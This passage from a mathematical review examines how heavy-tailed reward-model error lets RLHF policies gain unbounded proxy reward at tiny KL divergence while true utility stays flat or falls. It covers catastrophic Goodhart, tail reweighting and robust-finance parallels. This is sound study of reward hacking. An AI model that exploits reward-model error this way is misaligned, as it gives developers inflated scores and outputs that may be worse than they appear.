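| $10^6$ | 0.0197 | 0.014 | −1,000 |
| $10^8$ | 0.00266 | 0.0018 | −10,000 |
| $10^{12}$ | 0.00004 | 0.00003 | −1,000,000 |

True utility can fall even when the reward model is less wrong than one with its sign exactly reversed. Let $V = -\sqrt{X}$, so that harm grows only with the square root of the error. At $p = x^{-1/2}$, true utility settles $4/3$ below the base average. At $p = x^{-0.4}$, it falls without limit, even though the KL divergence still goes to zero.

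The paper's Corollary 1, that true utility approaches "a value no higher than the base policy", is therefore right about "no higher", but true utility need not approach any value, as the table shows. The stronger claim in Theorem 2, that the difference from the base average goes to zero, requires both tails to be light.

The lower tail of $V$ describes how bad the worst outputs are and how often the base policy produces them. If the worst text a model can produce is merely useless, the tail is bounded and the loss vanishes. But a light lower tail is a substantial assumption if the model can act in the world and the severity of its rare failures ranges over many orders of magnitude, as losses from disasters do.

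### Heavy-tailed true utility

If the upper tail of $V$ is heavy instead, Theorem 1 applies to $V$ itself, so some policies with almost no KL divergence have very large true gains. This does not imply that maximizing the proxy reward favors those policies.

The true gain does not vanish if the error is light-tailed, because very high proxy rewards then come almost entirely from high true utility, and tail reweighting raises both together. When the true utility $V$ and the error $X$ are both heavy-tailed, the answer depends on their joint distribution. Kwa told a reader who asked about this case that the result could be anything: finite utility with infinite error, the reverse, both infinite, or infinite utility with an error of minus infinity, each at arbitrarily low KL divergence.

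True utility can rise without limit even if its tail is lighter than the error's. (This calculation is an addition.) Let $V$ and $X$ be independent Pareto variables with tail indices 2.25 and 2. At a high threshold $t$, most outputs above it got there through a large error. A fraction of about $t^{-1/4}$ got there through high true utility, and these average about $1.8t$. With $p = t^{-1/2}$ they contribute a true gain of roughly

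$$t^{-1/2} \cdot t^{-1/4} \cdot 1.8\,t = 1.8\,t^{1/4}.$$

At $t = 10^{12}$ the true gain is about 1,800, which is tiny compared with the proxy gain of two million. But the policy achieves it with a KL divergence of 0.00004 nats, and the true gain keeps growing with $t$. A designer might be happy with such a policy, though nearly all of its measured improvement would be error.

### What independence adds

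For tail reweighting there is an exact formula for the true gain:

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{p-q}{1-q}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[V \mid U>t] - \mathbb{E}[V]\bigr).$$

It is a special case of a general identity. For any policy, the true gain equals the covariance, under the base policy, between $V$ and the ratio of new to old probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove this for the exponentially tilted policy that solves the KL-penalized problem. No such policy exists when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, but the identity does not depend on tilting. So the sign of the true gain depends on whether the new policy favors outputs that are better or worse than average.

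If $V$ and $X$ are independent, selecting for $U > t$ cannot lower the average of $V$. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves this in an exercise. For any fixed error $x$, selecting for $U > t$ means selecting for $V > t - x$, which cannot lower the average of $V$. Since this holds at every $x$, it holds overall.

The improvement is very small, however. Let $X$ be Pareto and let $V$ be normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. An output with true utility $v$ needs an error above $t - v$ to pass the threshold, and for large $t$ the probability of this is

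$$(t-v)^{-\alpha} \approx t^{-\alpha}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha v}{t}\right).$$

A better output is therefore only slightly more likely to pass. Averaging $v$ with these weights gives

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U>t] - \mathbb{E}[V] \approx \frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{t}.$$

(This estimate is also an addition.) With $\alpha = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, outputs that score above 10,000 are better than average by 0.0002. The policy that produces them 1% of the time has a true gain of 0.000002, while the Donsker–Varadhan upper bound on that gain is 0.51.

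Under independence, true utility returns to its base average even with hard selection. This is the 2023 theorem, which Kwa and colleagues restate as their Theorem 5. Besides independence, it requires that $V$ has a finite mean, that $X$ is subexponential, and that $t^k P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ goes to zero for some $k > 1$. Subexponential means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a high level about twice as often as one error does.

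The proof divides the possible values of $V$ into four ranges. Very negative values are rare to begin with, and selection makes them rarer. In a wide middle range, the tail of $X$ is so flat that selection hardly changes the distribution of $V$. In the third range, $V$ and $X$ would both have to be moderately large, which is unlikely because a sum of this kind usually gets large through one extreme term. The last condition is needed for the fourth range, where $V$ is close to $t$ or above it. These outputs are rare, but each has a true utility of at least about $t$, so they must be rarer than large errors by more than a factor of $t$ for their contribution to vanish. For Pareto tails, this means that the tail index of $V$ must exceed that of $X$ by more than 1, so the example with indices 2.25 and 2 does not meet the condition.

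Light-tailed error has the opposite effect under independence. Theorem 6 shows that if the tail of $X$ falls faster than every exponential, in a regular enough way, and $V$ has no upper bound, then selection raises the average of $V$ without limit. Theorem 4 reaches a similar conclusion for the KL-penalized problem as the penalty coefficient goes to zero. From these results, the tail of the error appears to determine whether the true gain vanishes.

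### Does dependence matter more than tails?

Several readers of the 2023 posts doubted this. One thought optimization was much more likely to fail because error depends on what people care about than because independent error has a heavy tail. Another gave the example of an expert who judges research proposals. The expert's ratings ordinarily track quality, but not when a proposal is skillfully manipulative, and the resulting error does not resemble independent noise.

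Kwa and colleagues largely accept the point. They write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". The reward models they tested look light-tailed, yet earlier experiments found that utility falls under optimization, and they suspect that dependence explains this. They did not find an easy way to weaken the assumption. A footnote in the paper gives an example in which light-tailed error is harmful even though it averages zero at every level of true utility. In the example, true utility $V$ is a standard normal variable, and the error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise.

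If the same error distribution applied to every output, regardless of $V$, outputs with a proxy reward of $t$ would have an average true utility of $t/5$, which grows without limit. In the counterexample, a very high proxy reward almost always comes from a mediocre output with a large error, because an accurate score that high is far less likely, so average true utility stays bounded. Making the reward model more accurate on the best and worst outputs has therefore removed the benefit of optimization.

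The footnote gives the limit of the average true utility as 0, but it is 1. Among the outputs with $V$ between −1 and 1, those near 1 need a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold, and with a normal tail they make up nearly all of the outputs that pass as $t$ grows. At $t = 100$ the average is about 0.96. The footnote's conclusion still holds because the limit is finite.

An error that averages zero can also reduce true utility. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* gives an example in which the error on bad outputs is equally likely to be a large positive number or its negative, and its size grows quickly as the outputs get worse. The reward model is right on average at every level of quality, but selection keeps only the positive errors, so the average true utility falls without limit.

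The same problem arises with a KL penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and shows that the spurious part adds an extra factor to the optimal policy. This factor depends on how the spurious part varies with true quality. In the notation used here, a KL-penalized optimum multiplies the base probability of a true utility $v$ by $e^{v/\beta}$ and by $\mathbb{E}[e^{X/\beta} \mid V=v]$. Under independence the second factor is the same for every $v$ and cancels. If it falls with $v$ faster than the first factor rises, training lowers true utility. When $V$ and $X$ are jointly normal, the result is especially simple (it is an addition to these sources):

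$$\text{true gain} = \rho\,\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between $V$ and $U$ under the base policy. This is the Donsker–Varadhan bound multiplied by the correlation. A perfect proxy attains the bound, and a negatively correlated one does harm at every KL divergence above zero, with no heavy tail anywhere.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the roles of tails and dependence in more detail. They keep the outputs with the highest measured scores and examine whether the score still correlates with the goal among them. They call Goodhart's law weak if further optimization is useless for the goal, and strong if it is harmful.

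For independent errors, their answer depends heavily on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the measure and the goal have an overall correlation of 0.99. If the errors are normal, their rule of thumb implies that selection remains informative even when it keeps only about the top two outputs in 100 billion. If the errors follow a power law, they warn that keeping fewer than the top 14% may backfire.

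The true gain vanishes because the average excess of a Pareto error over a threshold grows with the threshold. To exceed a score $m$, an output with true utility $v$ needs an error above $m - v$, so worse outputs need larger errors and, when they exceed $m$, do so by more on average. Among the selected outputs, the highest scores therefore tend to belong to the worse ones. As selection tightens, the average true utility first rises, then drops sharply and returns to its starting value, in agreement with Theorem 5.

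El-Mhamdi and Hoang then drop the independence assumption. In their worst case, the goal is the negative of an exponential variable, and the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal. Only the error's tail index varies, falling from 4 for the best outputs toward 3 for the worst. Selection eventually favors the outputs with the heaviest-tailed errors, which here are the bad ones, so it drives the average of the goal to minus infinity.

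Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, redefine these three terms by what happens to the goal. Goodhart's law is benign if the measure becomes uninformative but the goal still reaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong if the goal goes to its minimum. By these definitions, catastrophic Goodhart is usually weak.

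They prove that dependence does not change the outcome when the goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Their conclusion that this holds whenever both are light-tailed is too general. If the variables are jointly normal with variances of 1 for the goal and 4 for the error, and a covariance of −1.5, their formula gives an average goal of about $-m/4$ above a high threshold $m$. The counterexample in the footnote, which is light-tailed but not jointly normal, also contradicts the general claim.

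For heavy-tailed error, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong example in which the goal is exponential with mean 1 and the error is Pareto but tends to be large where the goal is near zero. The average goal among outputs above a reward threshold $m$ then falls like $m^{-\alpha}$, from which they conclude that a lighter tail makes matters worse. That conclusion depends on measuring optimization by the threshold, because a lighter tail leaves fewer outputs above a given threshold. If one instead selects the top fraction $q$ of outputs by error, which is equivalent to selecting by reward at high thresholds, their average goal is exactly $q$, whatever the tail index. (This restatement is not from their paper.)

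Both papers study selection rather than KL penalties, which limits what they imply for a policy close to its base. In both constructions the true utility $V$ has light tails on both sides, so the Donsker–Varadhan bound limits both gains and losses. In the worst case of El-Mhamdi and Hoang, a policy at a KL divergence of 0.00004 nats can lose at most about 0.009 in true utility, even though hard selection on the same reward drives true utility to minus infinity. In the strong case of Majka and El-Mhamdi, tail reweighting on the error lowers true utility by exactly $p - q$, which is one part in a million at the same KL divergence. As the KL divergence goes to zero, dependence between utility and error can change the average true utility only if $V$ has a heavy tail.

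## What does the tail index change?

Tail reweighting can raise the proxy reward without bound for any Pareto tail with a finite mean, whether $\alpha$ is 1.1 or 10. The tail index mainly determines how rare the necessary outputs are under the base policy. Below, the proxy reward follows an exact Pareto distribution starting at 1, except where a slowly varying factor is included.

### Which averages are finite

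We can divide rewards into ranges that double in size: 1 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on. Outputs in each range score twice as much as those in the range before, but are $2^\alpha$ times rarer, so each range contributes $2^{1-\alpha}$ times as much to the average reward as the previous one. With $\alpha = 2$ the contributions are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. With $\alpha = 1$ every range contributes $\ln 2$, and with $\alpha < 1$ the contributions grow from each range to the next, so in both cases the total is infinite.

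For $\alpha \le 1$, the theorem does not apply because the proxy gain is undefined. The penalized objective is still a problem for a designer, since it is infinite before training begins.

A small change to the policy can also make the infinite average finite. Suppose $\alpha = 1/2$ and a policy never scores above a million but otherwise keeps the base policy's relative probabilities. Its KL divergence from the base policy is only 0.001 nats, and its average proxy reward is exactly 1,000. This example is not from the published work. The Donsker–Varadhan bound on the true gain doesn't involve the proxy reward, so it also holds for $\alpha \le 1$.

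The same doubling argument works for higher moments. Each range contributes $2^{k-\alpha}$ times as much to the average of $U^k$ as the one before, so the average is finite exactly when $k < \alpha$. For $1 < \alpha \le 2$, as in the running example, the mean is finite and the variance is infinite. *Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) accordingly describes the tail index as the number of finite moments.

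The construction works however many finite moments the error has, because it needs only an infinite moment-generating function, and an exponential outgrows every power. The growth may start late. With $\alpha = 10$, the product $e^{0.01t}\,P(U>t)$ is about $2 \times 10^{-26}$ at $t = 1{,}000$, and anyone who stopped there would wrongly conclude that it goes to zero. At $t = 10{,}000$ it is about 2,700, and it keeps increasing without limit.

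A larger $\alpha$ raises the KL divergence per unit of probability moved, which is roughly $\alpha \ln t$. But $t$ eventually outgrows $\alpha \ln t$ however large $\alpha$ is.

### The slowly varying factor

For every $\delta > 0$, the factor $L$ in a regularly varying tail $L(t)\,t^{-\alpha}$ eventually lies between $t^{-\delta}$ and $t^{\delta}$, so $\ln(1/q)$ eventually lies between $(\alpha-\delta)\ln t$ and $(\alpha+\delta)\ln t$. The KL divergence depends on $q$ almost entirely through this logarithm.

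For example, let $\alpha = 2$ and $p = t^{-1/2}$, and suppose the tail at high thresholds is $t^{-2}\ln t$ instead of $t^{-2}$. At $t = 10^{12}$, the extra factor of $\ln t$ makes outputs above the threshold about 28 times as common under the base policy. The KL divergence falls by 8%, from 0.0000404 to 0.0000371 nats, and the proxy gain rises by about 2%.

$L$ matters when $\alpha$ is exactly on a boundary. If the tail is $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ at high thresholds, then $\alpha = 1$ but the mean is finite, so the theorem applies. The average excess over a threshold $t$ is then $t\ln t$, which grows faster than linearly. Similarly, the variance can be finite when $\alpha = 2$. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *On distributionally robust extreme value analysis*, state that the moment of order exactly $\alpha$ does not exist, which is true for the pure Pareto distribution but not for every $L$.

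### The same gain at the same KL divergence

To see what the tail index does change, fix the result and ask what it takes to get there. Suppose tail reweighting is to achieve a proxy gain of 100 at a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. For an exact Pareto tail,

$$\text{proxy gain} = \frac{p-q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\alpha\,(t-1)}{\alpha-1}, \qquad q = t^{-\alpha}.$$

Together with the formula for KL divergence, this determines both $t$ and $p$. (The numerical solutions are additions to the published work.)

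| Tail index $\alpha$ | Threshold $t$ | Base tail probability $q$ | Raised probability $p$ | Increase $p/q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,980 | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 1 in 207 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 25,300 | $2.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | 1 in 758 | 5,300 |
| 2 | 70,400 | $2.0 \times 10^{-10}$ | 1 in 1,407 | $3.5 \times 10^{6}$ |
| 3 | 182,900 | $1.6 \times 10^{-16}$ | 1 in 2,740 | $2.2 \times 10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 1,163,000 | $2.2 \times 10^{-61}$ | 1 in 12,900 | $3.5 \times 10^{56}$ |

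Between $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\alpha = 10$, the threshold rises 46-fold and the base policy's probability of exceeding it falls by 54 orders of magnitude. The base policy produces a suitable output about once in 4,200 attempts at $\alpha = 1.1$, but no feasible amount of sampling would produce one at $\alpha = 10$.

The threshold moves so little because the cost is logarithmic. Write $G$ for the proxy gain, $\varepsilon$ for the KL divergence, and $c = G(\alpha-1)/\alpha$. When $q$ is far below $p$, the threshold solves

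$$t \approx \frac{c}{\varepsilon}\,\bigl[(\alpha-1)\ln t + \ln c - 1\bigr].$$

For large $\alpha$ the right-hand side is roughly proportional to $\alpha \ln t$, so $t$ grows only a little faster than $\alpha$. But $q = t^{-\alpha}$ shrinks faster than exponentially as $\alpha$ grows, because $\alpha$ is the exponent and $t$ increases with it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the larger indices, because their rewards vary less. The standard deviation is 0.87 for $\alpha = 3$ and 0.12 for $\alpha = 10$, so a gain of 100 is about 115 standard deviations in one case and 805 in the other. That gain is still possible, whereas no policy could gain more than 0.018 at this KL divergence if the reward had an exponential tail with the same standard deviation as in the last row.

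Changing $\alpha$ does not improve the true utility a designer can hope for. If $V$ is sub-Gaussian with $\sigma = 1$, the true gain is at most 0.14 in every row, because the bound depends only on $\sigma$ and the KL divergence. If $V$ is normal and independent of the error, the earlier estimate for high thresholds gives a true gain of about $8 \times 10^{-8}$ for $\alpha = 1.5$ and $7 \times 10^{-10}$ for $\alpha = 10$.

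One can also fix the threshold and ask how often a policy could exceed it. Birghila and colleagues computed the highest possible probability of exceeding $t$ among all distributions within KL divergence $\varepsilon$ of a power law. At high thresholds it is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha \ln t}.$$

The highest attainable probability of exceeding $t$ is approximately $\varepsilon/(\alpha \ln t)$, so the tail index $\alpha$ enters only as a divisor. At $t = 10^6$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, raising $\alpha$ from 2 to 10 lowers the base probability from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-60}$, but lowers the highest attainable probability less than sevenfold, from 0.00052 to 0.000078. These are exact solutions; the approximation converges slowly and gives 0.00036 and 0.000072. Multiplying the approximation by the average reward above the threshold gives a proxy gain of about $\varepsilon t/\bigl((\alpha-1)\ln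 t\bigr)$, which goes to infinity as $t$ grows, for every $\alpha > 1$ and any fixed budget.

### Infinite expected reward within every KL budget

The result of Kruse and colleagues that every KL budget around a power law permits an infinite average also has a direct proof, which uses nothing beyond the tail probabilities. (The construction below is an addition to their proof.)

For $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, let $\pi_k$ be the base policy restricted to outputs with $U > 4^k$. The base policy exceeds this threshold with probability $4^{-\alpha k}$, so by the formula for hard selection

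$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0) = \alpha k \ln 4.$$

Now mix these policies, using $\pi_k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. These probabilities add up to 1. Call the mixture $\nu$. Every output of $\pi_k$ scores above $4^k$, so the average proxy reward of $\nu$ is at least

$$\sum_{k\ge1} 2^{-k}\cdot 4^k = \sum_{k\ge1} 2^k = \infty.$$

KL divergence is convex, so that of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its parts:

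$$\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi_0) \le \sum_{k\ge1} 2^{-k}\,\alpha k\ln 4 = 2\alpha\ln 4 \approx 2.77\,\alpha.$$

Each time the threshold quadruples, its weight halves, so its contribution to the average reward doubles. Its contribution to the KL divergence is proportional to $k/2^k$, which tends to zero.

As before, mixing with the base policy meets a tighter budget. A policy that uses $\nu$ with probability $w$ and the base policy otherwise has KL divergence at most $2.77\,\alpha w$, and its average is still infinite. A budget of 0.01 nats allows $w = 0.0018$ for $\alpha = 2$ and $w = 0.00036$ for $\alpha = 10$. A slowly varying factor changes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\,\|\,\pi_0)$ by an amount that is small compared with $k$, so the sum still converges.

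The argument extends to every heavy tail with a finite mean. We can replace $\pi_k$ with a tail-reweighted policy from Theorem 1 of Kwa and colleagues that has an average proxy reward above $4^k$ and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. Mixing these policies with the same weights as before gives an infinite average proxy reward and a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon$.

The tail of $\nu$ falls roughly like $t^{-1/2}$, whatever the tail index of the base policy. So even a base policy with $\alpha = 10$, which has nine finite moments, has policies arbitrarily close to it with $\alpha < 1$ and therefore an infinite mean.

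These policies all have an infinite score on the penalized objective for every penalty coefficient, so they tie even though their true utilities differ. Mixing a tiny amount of $\nu$ into any policy with finite KL divergence and finite average proxy reward gives the same infinite score, whether the original policy is good or bad.

Averages of the logarithm tell a very different story. If $U$ is Pareto, $\ln U$ is exponential with mean $1/\alpha$, which is light-tailed. At a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, no policy can raise the average of $\ln U$ by more than $0.148/\alpha$. With $\alpha = 2$, the geometric mean of the proxy reward can rise by at most 8%, even if its ordinary mean becomes infinite. (This bound, too, is an addition.)

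### The same problem in robust finance

The infinite averages first came up in work on guarding against errors in probability models. For example, an insurer may ask how large its expected loss could be if the true loss distribution lies within a given KL divergence of the one it fitted.

Watson and Holmes (2014), in *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions*, trace this approach to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions around 1950. Wald treated a decision as a game against a malevolent Nature, which answers every choice with the worst possible outcome. Watson and Holmes object that this is extremely pessimistic and ignores the evidence. In the later approach they review, Nature may choose only among distributions within a fixed KL divergence of the statistician's model. With the proxy reward in place of the loss, Nature's problem is exactly to maximize $\mathbb{E}_\pi[U]$ under a KL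 budget.

With a power-law loss, a KL budget does little to limit which alternative models Nature can choose. Kruse and colleagues sorted the original models into three classes by how fast $-\ln f(x)$ grows, because the average of this quantity determines which alternatives the budget permits.

KL divergence works well for light-tailed models. For example, any distribution with finite KL divergence from a normal distribution has a finite second moment, so the worst-case mean stays finite. Every KL budget above zero permits infinite means around power laws, and also around distributions such as the lognormal, which are heavy-tailed but not power laws.

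The middle class includes some practical cases. Kruse and colleagues used a Weibull distribution that other researchers had fitted to a solar particle event, which can endanger a spacecraft's crew. Above its 95th percentile, the fitted distribution averages about 24, but the worst-case average under any KL budget is infinite.

They also proved that a small budget allows the same kinds of tail as a large one. One can bring a heavier-tailed alternative close to the original model by keeping the original density up to a high point $M$ and using the alternative's density beyond it, rescaled so that the total probability above $M$ stays the same. As $M$ rises, the divergence goes to zero, but the tail keeps its shape.

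In the running example, let $\alpha = 2$ and $M = 1{,}000$, and replace the tail above $M$ with one of index 1. (This calculation is an addition to the paper.) Unlike a tail-reweighted policy, the new policy exceeds 1,000 exactly as often as the base policy, once in a million outputs, and all lower rewards keep their probabilities. It differs from the base policy only in how far above 1,000 those outputs score. Its KL divergence from the base policy is $10^{-6}(1-\ln 2)$, or about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ nats, and its expected proxy reward is infinite.

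Kruse and colleagues credit three earlier works with hinting at the problem. Glasserman and Xu's *Robust risk measurement and model risk* (2014) proposed replacing KL divergence with a polynomial divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio. Watson and Holmes's paper and Schneider and Schweizer's *Robust measurement of (heavy-tailed) risks* proposed truncating the original model at a high value. Kruse and colleagues reply that the level of truncation is always somewhat arbitrary.

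Blanchet and Murthy studied the question for extreme events, such as the wind speed that a skyscraper is expected to face once in 1,000 years. They showed that every KL budget around a Pareto model permits tails as heavy as $1/\ln^2 x$, which is heavier than any power law. They call such worst-case analyses "neither useful nor interesting" and recommend other divergences.

Their $1/\ln^2 x$ is compatible with the larger $\varepsilon/(\alpha\ln t)$ of Birghila and colleagues, who solve a separate problem at each threshold, so the worst distribution may change with the threshold. No single distribution can have a tail proportional to $1/\ln t$ throughout, because its average of $\ln U$ would be infinite, which a finite KL divergence from a Pareto model rules out.

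The mathematics carries over to RLHF, but the maximization has a different purpose. In finance the adversary is imaginary, so an analyst who gets an infinite worst case can dismiss the model behind it as implausible or choose another divergence. In RLHF an optimizer actually chooses the policy, and developers may then deploy it, so its implausibility as a description of the world doesn't matter. Training may not reach that policy, though, because the outputs it relies on are hard to find, and how hard depends heavily on the tail index.

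The tail index does matter for other divergences, such as the Rényi divergence of order $r > 1$, $\frac{1}{r-1}\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[(\pi/\pi_0)^r]$. By Hölder's inequality, bounding this divergence also bounds the expected proxy reward if the proxy reward has a finite moment of order $r/(r-1)$ under the base policy. Zhang and colleagues assume this moment condition when they derive the optimal policy under a Rényi budget. For a Pareto tail, the condition is $\alpha > r/(r-1)$, so order 2 requires $\alpha > 2$. Below this cut-off, every Rényi budget again permits an infinite expected proxy reward. As $r$ falls to 1, Rényi divergence approaches KL divergence and the required index goes to infinity, which is why KL divergence has no finite cut-off.

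## What happens if the limits are taken in a different order?

In Theorem 1, the threshold goes to infinity and the KL divergence goes to zero together. Developers instead fix a penalty coefficient or a KL budget and let training raise the reward as far as it can. Whether the true gain still vanishes depends on which quantity stays fixed while the others change. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below again use a proxy reward that is exactly Pareto from 1 upwards, and numerical examples use $\alpha = 2$.

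### A fixed penalty and no cap

Suppose first that $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{U/\beta}]$ is finite. Exponential tilting then gives a policy $\pi^*$, and the algebra behind the Donsker–Varadhan inequality shows that every policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{U/\beta}\bigr] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The last term is never positive, and it is zero only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So the tilted policy is the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum value is $\beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{U/\beta}]$.

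With an exponential reward of mean 2, an optimum exists for every $\beta$ above 2. It is also exponential, as Kruse and colleagues point out in the context of finance. At $\beta = 10$, its mean is 2.5 and its KL divergence is 0.027 nats. At $\beta = 2$ or below, the normalizing expectation is infinite and there is no optimum, but a developer can restore it by raising $\beta$ above 2.

With a Pareto reward, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{U/\beta}]$ is infinite for every $\beta$. The objective is therefore unbounded, as Theorem 1 implies, and no penalty is large enough to restore a unique optimum.

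The same obstacle arises in economics. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) considers a planner who redistributes job opportunities among workers and incurs a penalty for KL divergence from the existing distribution. The best plan is an exponential tilt of that distribution, if such a tilt exists. When the benefit grows faster than linearly with a worker's opportunities, even an exponential tail is too heavy for the tilt to exist. The paper treats restrictions on the tail as substantive.

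An infinite objective is little help in identifying which policies are good at raising it. Three choices of the raised probability $p$ illustrate this as the threshold $t$ grows: $p = t^{-s}$ with $0 < s < 1$, as in the vanishing-KL construction; $p = 1/2$; and $p = 1$, which is hard selection. The KL divergence goes to zero for $p = t^{-s}$, is about $\frac{\alpha}{2}\ln t - \ln 2$ for $p = 1/2$, and is exactly $\alpha\ln t$ for $p = 1$. In these last two cases it goes to infinity only logarithmically, while the reward grows in proportion to $t$. The penalized objective therefore goes to infinity for all three choices. The figures for $t = 10^6$ and $\beta = 10$ are as follows.

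| Raised probability $p$ | Proxy gain | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy gain minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^{-1/2} = 0.001$ | 2,000 | 0.0197 | 2,000 |
| $1/2$ | 999,999 | 13.1 | 999,868 |
| $1$ | 1,999,998 | 27.6 | 1,999,722 |

At this threshold the objective clearly prefers hard selection. For tail reweighting at a given $t$, the best $p$ satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{q}{1-q}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}, \qquad \Delta = \mathbb{E}[U \mid U>t] - \mathbb{E}[U \mid U\le t].$$

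Since $\Delta$ is close to $2t$ here, the exponential soon outweighs the small factor $q = t^{-2}$. At $\beta = 10$ and a threshold of 100, the best $p$ is already 0.99997.

But nothing fixes the threshold $t$. A policy with $p = t^{-1/2}$ and $t = 10^{12}$ gains two million at a penalty of 0.0004, which beats the last row of the table. Hard selection at $t = 10^{12}$ does better still, and there is always another policy that improves on the last. So under a fixed penalty, there is no reason to expect the vanishing-KL policies in particular. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and KL divergence both go to infinity, "potentially allowing" true utility to do the same.

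Once the KL divergence is free to grow, the relationship between utility and error determines whether true utility rises, falls or barely changes. In the earlier example with $V = \ln X$, setting the threshold on the error at $10^6$ gives true gains of 0.014, 6.9 and 13.8 for the three choices of $p$. With $V = -\ln X$, the policies lose those amounts. If $V$ is normal and independent of the error, even hard selection changes $V$ by only about two millionths of its variance, because the threshold is so high.

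### A fixed KL budget

With a budget $\varepsilon$ instead of a penalty, the best attainable average reward is

$$\sup_{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \inf_{\beta>0}\Bigl(\beta\varepsilon + \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[e^{U/\beta}\bigr]\Bigr).$$

In risk management, this number is called the entropic value-at-risk. *Robust Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (2026) gives the formula for bounded losses on a finite set of outcomes, where $\beta$ is the marginal loss per nat implied by the budget. For each $\beta$, the expression in brackets is a Donsker–Varadhan upper bound, and the formula takes the lowest of these bounds.

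*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) shows that when the reward is normally distributed, the optimum is the same normal distribution shifted up by $\sigma\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$, so a budget of 0.01 nats raises the mean by 0.14 standard deviations. With a Pareto reward, the bracketed expression is infinite at every $\beta$, which again shows that every budget above zero permits unbounded reward.

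*Measuring Model Risk* (2013) notes a borderline case between these two, in which the optimal value is finite but no distribution reaches it. This can happen when the reward has the density proportional to $e^{-v}/v^3$ for $v \ge 1$, from the discussion of Theorem 2. The following numbers are not from the paper. Tilting can raise the average reward to 2, at a KL divergence of 0.483 nats. Under a larger KL budget $\varepsilon$, the best average is $1.517 + \varepsilon$, which policies approach by giving ever smaller probabilities to ever more extreme outputs. Each additional nat then raises this limit by exactly one unit of reward. With a Pareto tail, the KL divergence needed to gain a unit of reward in this way falls to zero.

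When the budget stays fixed, unbounded proxy reward implies very little about true utility. A mixture argument, also an addition, shows this. Let $\pi$ be any policy within the budget, and let $\rho$ be a tail-reweighted policy with enormous proxy reward and a KL divergence below $\varepsilon$. The mixture that uses $\rho$ with probability $w$ and $\pi$ otherwise stays within the budget by convexity, even if $\pi$ uses all of it. If we make $w$ small and then choose a more extreme $\rho$, the mixture can keep nearly all of $\pi$'s true gain or loss and still have arbitrarily high proxy reward.

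For example, let $V$ be a standard normal variable, independent of a Pareto error, and let $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The best policy for $V$ has a true gain of 0.141. Mixing in 1% of the policy that reweights the error above $10^{12}$ (whose KL divergence is 0.00004 nats) lowers the true gain only to 0.140 but raises the proxy gain from 0.141 to about 20,000. Starting from the worst policy for $V$ instead gives the same proxy gain and a true loss of 0.140.

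Under a fixed KL budget $\varepsilon$, the proxy reward can grow without bound while the true gain takes any value the budget alone permits. The Donsker–Varadhan bound forces the true gain to zero only when $\varepsilon$ goes to zero.

### A cap on the reward

Real rewards are bounded, which we can model simply by replacing $U$ with $\min(U, B)$ for some cap $B$. The tilted policy then exists for every $\beta > 0$, and we can study how the optimum changes as $B$ grows instead of working with infinite averages.

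To gain $M$ under a high cap, a policy can move a probability of about $M/B$ to outputs at the cap. The base policy produces those with probability $B^{-\alpha}$, so the usual approximation for tail reweighting gives a KL divergence of about

$$\frac{M}{B}\bigl[(\alpha-1)\ln B + \ln M - 1\bigr].$$

A proxy gain of 100 requires 0.128 nats of KL divergence when the cap is $10^4$, 0.0017 nats when it is $10^6$, and about $3 \times 10^{-9}$ nats when it is $10^{12}$.

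The order of the limits determines whether the proxy gain vanishes. If the cap $B$ is fixed, the capped reward lies in an interval of width $B - 1$, so the sub-Gaussian bound limits the proxy gain to $(B-1)\sqrt{\varepsilon/2}$, which vanishes as the budget $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. If the budget is fixed at 0.01 nats and the cap rises, the largest possible proxy gain grows without bound, from about 527 at $B = 10^6$ to about 218 million at $B = 10^{12}$. At high caps it is roughly $\varepsilon B/(\alpha\ln B)$, so cutting the budget a hundredfold does little to reduce the gain if the cap also rises a hundredfold.

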